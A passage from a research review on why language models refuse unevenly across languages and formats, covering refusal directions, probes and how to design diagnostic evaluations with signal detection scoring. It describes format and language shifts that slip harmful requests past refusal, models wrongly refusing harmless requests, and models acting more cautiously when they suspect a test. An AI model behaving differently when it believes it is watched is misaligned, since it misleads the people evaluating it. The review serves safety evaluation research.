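Their results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Wang and colleagues changed activity along the direction and observed whether refusals changed, while Oppong and colleagues measured whether harmful requests produce that activity. The same direction can control refusal in every input format even if harmful requests in some formats don't activate it. In those formats, the model may fail to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm without activating the direction.

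### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked separately for the internal signal that a request is harmful and the signal that leads the model to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They focused mainly on cases where the model had made a mistake.

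When the model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the prompt it resembled the state for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the state at the end of the request mainly encodes harm, while the state at the end of the prompt mainly encodes whether to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

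Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the experimenters needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction seems to affect how it responds.

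When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Because "No" is itself a word of refusal, the direction may only have made negative words more likely. In a discussion under their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that it may work in this shallow way, by eliciting refusal words instead of a real decision to decline. This possibility doesn't weaken the evidence that the harmfulness direction is distinct.

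These experiments used English attack prompts and models that are now old, but they clarify the multilingual results. Wang and colleagues took their directions from the end of the prompt, and they acknowledge that a model must identify harm before that point. Their direction may therefore represent the model's decision to refuse better than its recognition of harm.

*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post, suggests where the two parts come from. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished chat model, and those from any later training stage had a much stronger effect. This would fit mismatched generalization if pretraining taught the model to recognise harm in many languages and safety training connected that recognition to refusal in only some of them. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen the connection by training the two directions to work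 together, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### Testing the intermediate picture

Together, these results suggest that models have a shared refusal mechanism that some formats fail to trigger. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested this on Wang and colleagues' three models, using a version of PolyRefuse extended to 23 languages. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score requests in the others.

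In most languages, a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Even the weakest results were far above chance, although Qwen, for example, refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones, which could stop a model from refusing them. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 3, and that English requests score about 5 if harmful and 0 if harmless. If the scores in Khmer are 2 and −3, the two groups are just as far apart as in English, but the model refuses neither.

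To test whether the models could use this information, the experimenters trained a small classifier on the activations and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They then added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained usable information about harm that their ordinary refusals did not reflect.

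The models could partly recognise harm in these languages, but the signal was too weak to reach a refusal threshold that suited better-resourced languages. This is shallow behaviour by the definition used here, although the models weren't relying on English trigger words.

This explanation doesn't account for every failure, and the remaining failures differed across the three models, even though the models are similar in size and age. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still got through as harmless, so the information was missing or hard to read. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of the requests that got through, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added. Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between the two kinds.

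The refusal rates are also uncertain. On what appear to be the same Yoruba requests, Gemma refused 67% according to the judge in this experiment and 43% according to the judge Wang and colleagues used.

#### A larger reasoning model

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. They used pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At a middle layer, the harm direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those in the Indian languages. It was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

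Adding the harm direction once, as the model read the prompt, had no lasting effect. Adding it at every step as the model wrote turned 65% of the harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The model refused only 4% of harmless requests. The decision to refuse apparently develops while the model reasons, so measuring only at the prompt could miss part of it.

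The model detects harm less strongly in the Indian languages than in English, and this may be part of the reason it fails to refuse. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 units long in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about seven points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their data support only the weaker claim that detection doesn't fail completely.

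Other work also suggests that a model's recognition of harm can weaken along with its tendency to refuse. Karne found that Gemma 4 31B's internal reading of harm fell as the wording of a request became softer, though the intent did not change. Ifebi and colleagues likewise describe a harm signal that is present but too weak to cross the refusal threshold. The shared mechanism may not be universal, since *When Safety Speaks a Language* found that it held in only some model architectures.

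### How measurements of harm can mislead

Probes can be accurate for the wrong reasons. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes trained to detect harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of the meaning of harm.

PolyRefuse is vulnerable to this problem. Its harmful requests come from safety-testing datasets and its harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as harm. A direction that responded only to words about crime would separate them well in any language where the model knew those words. This affects the results of Wang and colleagues, Ivanova and the 23-language experiment. Kompella and Mahajan's paired requests are a better test, because each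 harmful request is matched with a similar harmless one.

The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* shows that a direction can be badly misleading. It compared requests and statements about harmful and harmless subjects, such as bombs and candles, in nine small models. The direction it tested responded about eight times as strongly to grammatical form (request or statement) as to whether the subject was harmful. But the post built that direction from stock phrases of refusal and agreement, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the refusal directions above.

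Activity along a refusal direction may not mean that the model has recognized harm, even when that activity causes refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared requests that a model should decline because they are unsafe with questions it should decline because it can't know the answer. They matched each with a similar request that the model could answer. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79, so they largely overlapped. A model that is weak in Bashkir might therefore show activity along the safety refusal direction because it doesn't know how to answer, and a researcher could mistake that for recognition of harm.

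Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified eleven directions and found that the kind of refusal depended on which one the experimenters used. For instance, some refusals cited the model's inability to do the task.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, many of them from 2024. Outsiders can't record the activations of leading commercial models, so they can't tell whether those models refuse more evenly because they recognize harm better or because recognition more reliably leads to refusal. The multilingual experiments also leave out ciphers and encodings, where a model may have to decode a request before any signal of harm can appear.

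## How to design a diagnostic evaluation

Many of the experiments in earlier sections left several explanations open because they lacked a comparison, such as harmless requests in the same format or a comprehension check. Most of these comparisons take little extra work if the tester plans them from the start.

### Invariance tests and contrast sets

The basic structure comes from two ideas for testing older language software. One is the *invariance test*, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then checks whether the output stays the same, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a program that rates tweets about airlines as positive or negative shouldn't change its rating when a tweet mentions Denver instead of San Jose. Google's commercial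 program failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names and 10.2% of those that swapped two neighbouring letters.

Sending the same harmful request in two formats tests whether a model's refusal is invariant to format. This test is weak by itself because a model that refuses every request passes it.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed testing models with small edits that change the right answer. One of their tasks is to judge whether a caption fits a pair of photographs. If a true caption mentions two chow dogs, changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes it false but leaves nearly every other word in place. Models did up to 25% worse on these *contrast sets* than on the original tests, which suggests they had relied partly on shortcuts. The strictest score, *contrast consistency*, counts a set only if the model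 gets every item right. XSTest applies the same principle to harmless questions and near-identical harmful ones.

A format test can combine the two ideas by turning each request into a family of four:

| Request | Plain English | New format |
|---|---|---|
| How do I change the lock on my front door? | Should answer | Should answer |
| How do I get past the lock on my neighbour's front door? | Should refuse | Should refuse |

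Each row is an invariance test and each column is a contrast set. A model that refuses everything passes no families. The score is strict, since a model that gets each cell right 95% of the time, independently, passes only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of families. Readers should therefore compare it with the share of plain-English pairs the model gets right, which would be about 90% in this example.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every relevant edit. They also advise against watching a model's answers while writing the edits, since the set would then mostly capture that model's quirks.

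### Choosing requests and formats

The harmless requests should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, and some should look dangerous enough that the model wrongly refuses them in plain English. If it refuses fewer of them when the format changes, that suggests it was reacting to trigger words it no longer recognizes. If it refuses too few in plain English, the drop will be too small to detect.

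The formats should range from slight changes to large ones, such as misspellings, dialect, translation into well-resourced and low-resource languages, transliteration, a common encoding and an unfamiliar cipher. A format that looks strange to a person may be easy for a model, so testers should order the formats by how many harmless requests the model understands in each. In formats the model understands well, refusals of harmful requests should continue if they depend on meaning, but start to fall if they depend on surface features.

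When an evaluation compares two versions of the same kind of shift, both also need to change the input by similar amounts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* compared translating a request's instruction with translating its harmful content. It translated the same number of passages in each case, but the passages differed in length.

The evaluation should include at least one format that is absent from the model's safety training. Only the developer can be sure of that, but an outside tester can invent a format, keep it private and replace it after use. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluation recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. It also warns that a translated test can leak into training through its English original. The model might then refuse a request in any format because it has seen that request before.

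The instructions that explain a new format can change a model's behaviour by themselves, so the tester should also send those instructions with the request in plain text, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Without this control, they would have wrongly attributed most of Llama's blanket refusal to the look-alike characters.

### Checking meaning and comprehension

Native speakers should check that each version asks for the same thing, sounds equally threatening and suggests the same kind of user. Evaluators could also show each person only one version and ask how a sensible assistant should respond, much as the medical experiments did with physicians. If their answers differ between versions, a model's answers may reasonably differ too.

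A model judge is a poor substitute for these people. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* used one to check whether requests kept their intent after partial translation, and it rejected 24 English copyright requests that nobody had altered. Only 190 of the 300 harmful requests passed all the checks. Just 3 of the 20 on chemical and biological topics remained, and none of the 45 on copyright. Such filtering can change what a test covers, so testers should report which requests they dropped.

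For the comprehension control, the tester can ask the model to restate the harmless requests in plain English. A model may refuse to restate the harmful ones, but the harmless ones seem to be a fair stand-in. Zhang and colleagues found that models decoded harmful and harmless requests at rates within two points of each other in 15 of 16 comparisons. The scoring should allow small errors, because their first rule required an exact copy and counted nearly perfect decodings as failures.

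### Collecting and judging the answers

A model's responses to the same request can vary, especially in low-resource languages, so each request needs several samples. When Zhang and colleagues reran a condition, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests changed by 1 to 6 points. They also estimated that if four identical models were each given 100 harmful requests in plain text, their highest and lowest refusal rates would typically differ by about eight points.

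Because each request appears in every format, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the requests where the outcome switched. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests in English and 94 in another format, and all five switches go the same way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided result would be

$$p = 2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.06$$

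so even this difference could be luck.

The limit on reply length also matters, because it can cut off more answers in some formats than in others. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's answers, and that share varied by 6.8 percentage points between formats. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share of answers cut off to 0.8%.

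Judges need at least three categories: refusals, answers and off-target replies. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* adds a useful fourth, for replies in which the model declines because of the language rather than the harm. Testers should also check for replies that only repeat the encoded text, which Zhang and colleagues' judge counted as refusals.

A model judge that works in English may fail in other languages, so testers should validate it in each language they use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, had native speakers review a model judge's labels in five Indian languages. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The reviewers could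 see the judge's labels, which probably made them agree more often.

Judging errors can also create false differences between models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) rechecked 218,901 replies that a small judge model had labelled as refusals and found that 36.5% probably were not refusals. People agreed with 89% of the corrections they checked. The errors were concentrated in models that write long, off-topic replies. For one of these models, correcting the labels reduced the score drop attributed to safety training from 20.5 points to 1.9.

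Mistakes in an evaluation often make a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found in their own testing, six of which inflated apparent safety. A broken test tends to record no successful attacks, and few people look for bugs when the results are good.

Finally, the tester should run the model with and without any external filters or, if that isn't possible, count the filters' blocks separately.

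### Could an odd format look like a test?

Some models are more cautious when they think someone is testing them. If an odd format makes a model suspect a test, it may refuse requests that it would answer for a real user. Such suspicion is a serious problem for evaluations in general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

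Format affects whether small models classify a prompt as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details, compared with about 60% in models near 12 billion parameters. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. The trend suggests that leading models rely less on format.

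Researchers can also mistake a model's response to format for suspicion that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for test awareness in an 8-billion-parameter model may mostly detect the layout of benchmark questions. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that varying layout and context separately recovers a real signal of context.

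To measure how much suspicion of being tested could affect refusals, Garg and colleagues told four open models, in English and five Indian languages, that the conversation was a scored safety test. Refusals rose by an average of 13.8 points for harmful requests and 3.9 for harmless ones. The rise for harmful requests was larger in the Indian languages (14.4 points) than in English (10.6), which brought their refusal rates level. Suspicion could therefore hide a real gap between languages. Because the experimenters announced the test, these figures don't show how much suspicion an odd format arouses by itself.

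Discarding the answers that mention a test wouldn't solve the problem. In one comparison in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), 76.3% of answers whose reasoning mentioned testing were refusals, compared with 67.2% of the others, but more harmful requests may prompt both the mention and the refusal. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* by suppressing neurons linked to mentioning a test in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Refusals fell even in answers that never mentioned a test, and the written mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half of it came from those neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so the two behaviours partly depend on the same neurons.

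It is better to vary suspicion and format separately, by sending requests in plain English and in the odd format, each with and without a note announcing a test. If the odd format already makes the model suspicious, the note should raise refusals less there than in plain English. This works only if the refusal rate isn't near its maximum without the note. Gemma 3 27B, for example, refused 93% of harmful requests in Kannada before Garg and colleagues told it about a test.

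### Scoring with signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer over the other. When applied to refusal, the theory uses the harm score and threshold described earlier, and assumes that the scores of harmful requests and those of harmless requests each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

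Place the centres of the two curves at $d'/2$ and $-d'/2$, measured in standard deviations, and the threshold at $c$. Let $H$ be the refusal rate for harmful requests and $F$ the rate for harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(95\%) \approx 1.64$. Then

$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(F) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

and solving for the two unknowns gives

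$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, the *criterion*, is positive if the model leans towards answering and negative if it leans towards refusing.

Suppose a model has these refusal rates, which are invented:

| Format | Harmful refused ($H$) | Harmless refused ($F$) | $d'$ | Criterion |
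|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Welsh | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Morse code | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

The model separates harmful from harmless requests much less well in both new formats, but its threshold shifts towards answering for Welsh and towards refusing for Morse code. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a serious failure in Welsh and missed the problem in Morse code.

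The difference between $H$ and $F$ is easier to understand, but it changes whenever the threshold moves. If switching to Welsh had moved only the threshold, lowering $H$ to 50%, $F$ would have dropped to 0.05%. The difference would have shrunk from 90 points to 50, even though the model could still tell the two groups apart equally well. In the example $F$ stays at 5%, so the model has become worse at telling them apart.

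Off-target replies can distort these scores. Suppose the same model, with its English refusal rates of 95% and 5%, understands only half the requests in some format and replies to the rest with nonsense. If nonsense counts as not refusing, $H$ is 47.5% and $F$ is 2.5%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.90 and a criterion of 1.01. That looks much like the Welsh result, although the model's refusals haven't changed on the requests it understands. The tester should therefore also calculate the scores on only the requests the model understood, and calculate the English scores on those same requests.

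The method can be tried on the refusal rates Zhang and colleagues reported for plain text and mathematical bold letters. The models they tested are small and date from 2024.

| Model | $d'$, plain | $d'$, bold | Criterion, plain | Criterion, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.63 | 2.42 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2.64 | 1.40 | −0.33 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.69 | 0.46 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

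The scores are consistent with the earlier interpretation of these refusal rates. Qwen barely changed. Llama lost most of its discrimination, but its criterion stayed the same. Tülu lost discrimination, and its criterion also shifted much more towards answering. Missing trigger words could explain both of Tülu's changes if those words had been more common in the harmful requests, because losing them would lower the scores for harmful requests more than the scores for harmless ones.

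Small samples make these scores imprecise. With 100 requests of each kind, the 95% margin of error on $d'$ is about 0.6 for the English row of the invented example and 0.5 for the other two. Researchers could easily distinguish the English score from the Welsh one, but they couldn't determine whether Welsh or Morse code had the lower $d'$. A refusal rate of 0% or 100% would make $d'$ infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the rate.

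Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this scoring on 13 models. The average criterion was 0.30 with system prompts that urged refusal and 0.55 with those that urged direct answers, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. The effect on $d'$ was smaller and less consistent. A tester should therefore use the same system prompt in every format, or an effect of the prompt could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

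They also caution that $d'$ depends on which requests the test includes and doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm. Similarly, the criterion rises both when the model becomes more permissive and when every request scores lower in the new format, and refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. With enough models and repeated answers, the item response model that researchers applied to MultiJail can also estimate each request's difficulty.

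### XL-SafetyBench and the Frontier Model Forum brief

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies one part of this procedure on a large scale. It has 5,500 cases for ten country-language pairs, which two native speakers per country helped select. Most of the cases are attack prompts about local harms, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. When an attack fails, the judge records whether the model refused or gave an irrelevant or incoherent reply. The share of irrelevant or incoherent replies is called the Neutral-Safe Rate.

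The Neutral-Safe Rate, the share of replies that are irrelevant or incoherent, was close to zero for the ten leading models. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower harmful compliance tended to have a higher Neutral-Safe Rate (a correlation of −0.81). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a reply can't be both harmful and irrelevant. But of the seven local models with harmful compliance below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than real refusals. CroissantLLM, a French model, had harmful compliance of only 8.0% but scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

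The benchmark also includes harmless tasks with a cultural mistake hidden in them, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye. The leading models recognised 83.2% of the mistakes when the request was short and direct, but 49.9% when the mistakes were part of a longer task. Evaluations of refusal could use the same comparison, since a model may recognise a harm when it is the whole subject of a request but miss the same harm when it is a passing detail.

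XL-SafetyBench lacks much of what a format test needs. It has no matched harmless requests for its attack prompts, so it can't provide $F$. Each country has its own prompts, so a difference between Hindi and Japanese may come from the requests rather than the language. Choi and colleagues also kept only attacks that had worked on one of three other models, a practice Gardner and colleagues advise against. Their judge agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of 0.66), and they checked this agreement in seven of the ten countries.

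The Frontier Model Forum's brief on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is guidance, not a benchmark. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, validating judges in each language, and having native speakers with technical expertise write and grade the tests. It also recommends breaking down results by language, script, type of harm and disagreement between raters, because a single overall score could hide a serious failure in one language.

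But the brief doesn't call for matched harmless requests or comprehension controls, so a model that refused everything in Hausa, or understood none of it, could do well. This is partly because the brief has a different purpose and is mainly about how much a model would help an attacker. Its preference for tests written by native speakers also makes it harder to send the same request in every format. One compromise would be to write the original requests in several languages and translate each into all the others, so that English isn't always the source.

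### Reading the results

The table compares a new format with plain English. It covers only requests that the model understands, except where it mentions off-target replies. Real results may combine several of these patterns.

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Other evidence | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as many | About as many | Safety training left the format out | Refusal depends on meaning |
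| About as many | About as many | Refusals of harmful requests fall in a new private format | The model learned to refuse in particular formats |
| Fewer | Fewer | The explanatory instructions have no such effect on plain text | The new format removed surface features that triggered refusal |
| Fewer | More | The model often mislabels harmful requests when asked | The model recognises harm less well |
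| Fewer | About as many | The instructions also reduce refusals in plain text, and the model can label the requests harmful | Another objective outweighs refusal |
| About as many or more | Many more | The model answers the same harmless requests in plain text | The format or its instructions trigger refusal |
| More | Slightly more | Announcing a test raises refusals in plain English but hardly changes them in the new format | The format makes the model suspect a test |
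| Fewer | Fewer | Off-target replies to both kinds of request | The model doesn't understand the format |
| Fewer, but only with the filter on | Fewer or about as many, with the filter on | Refusal rates match across formats with the filter off | The external filter misses the new format |
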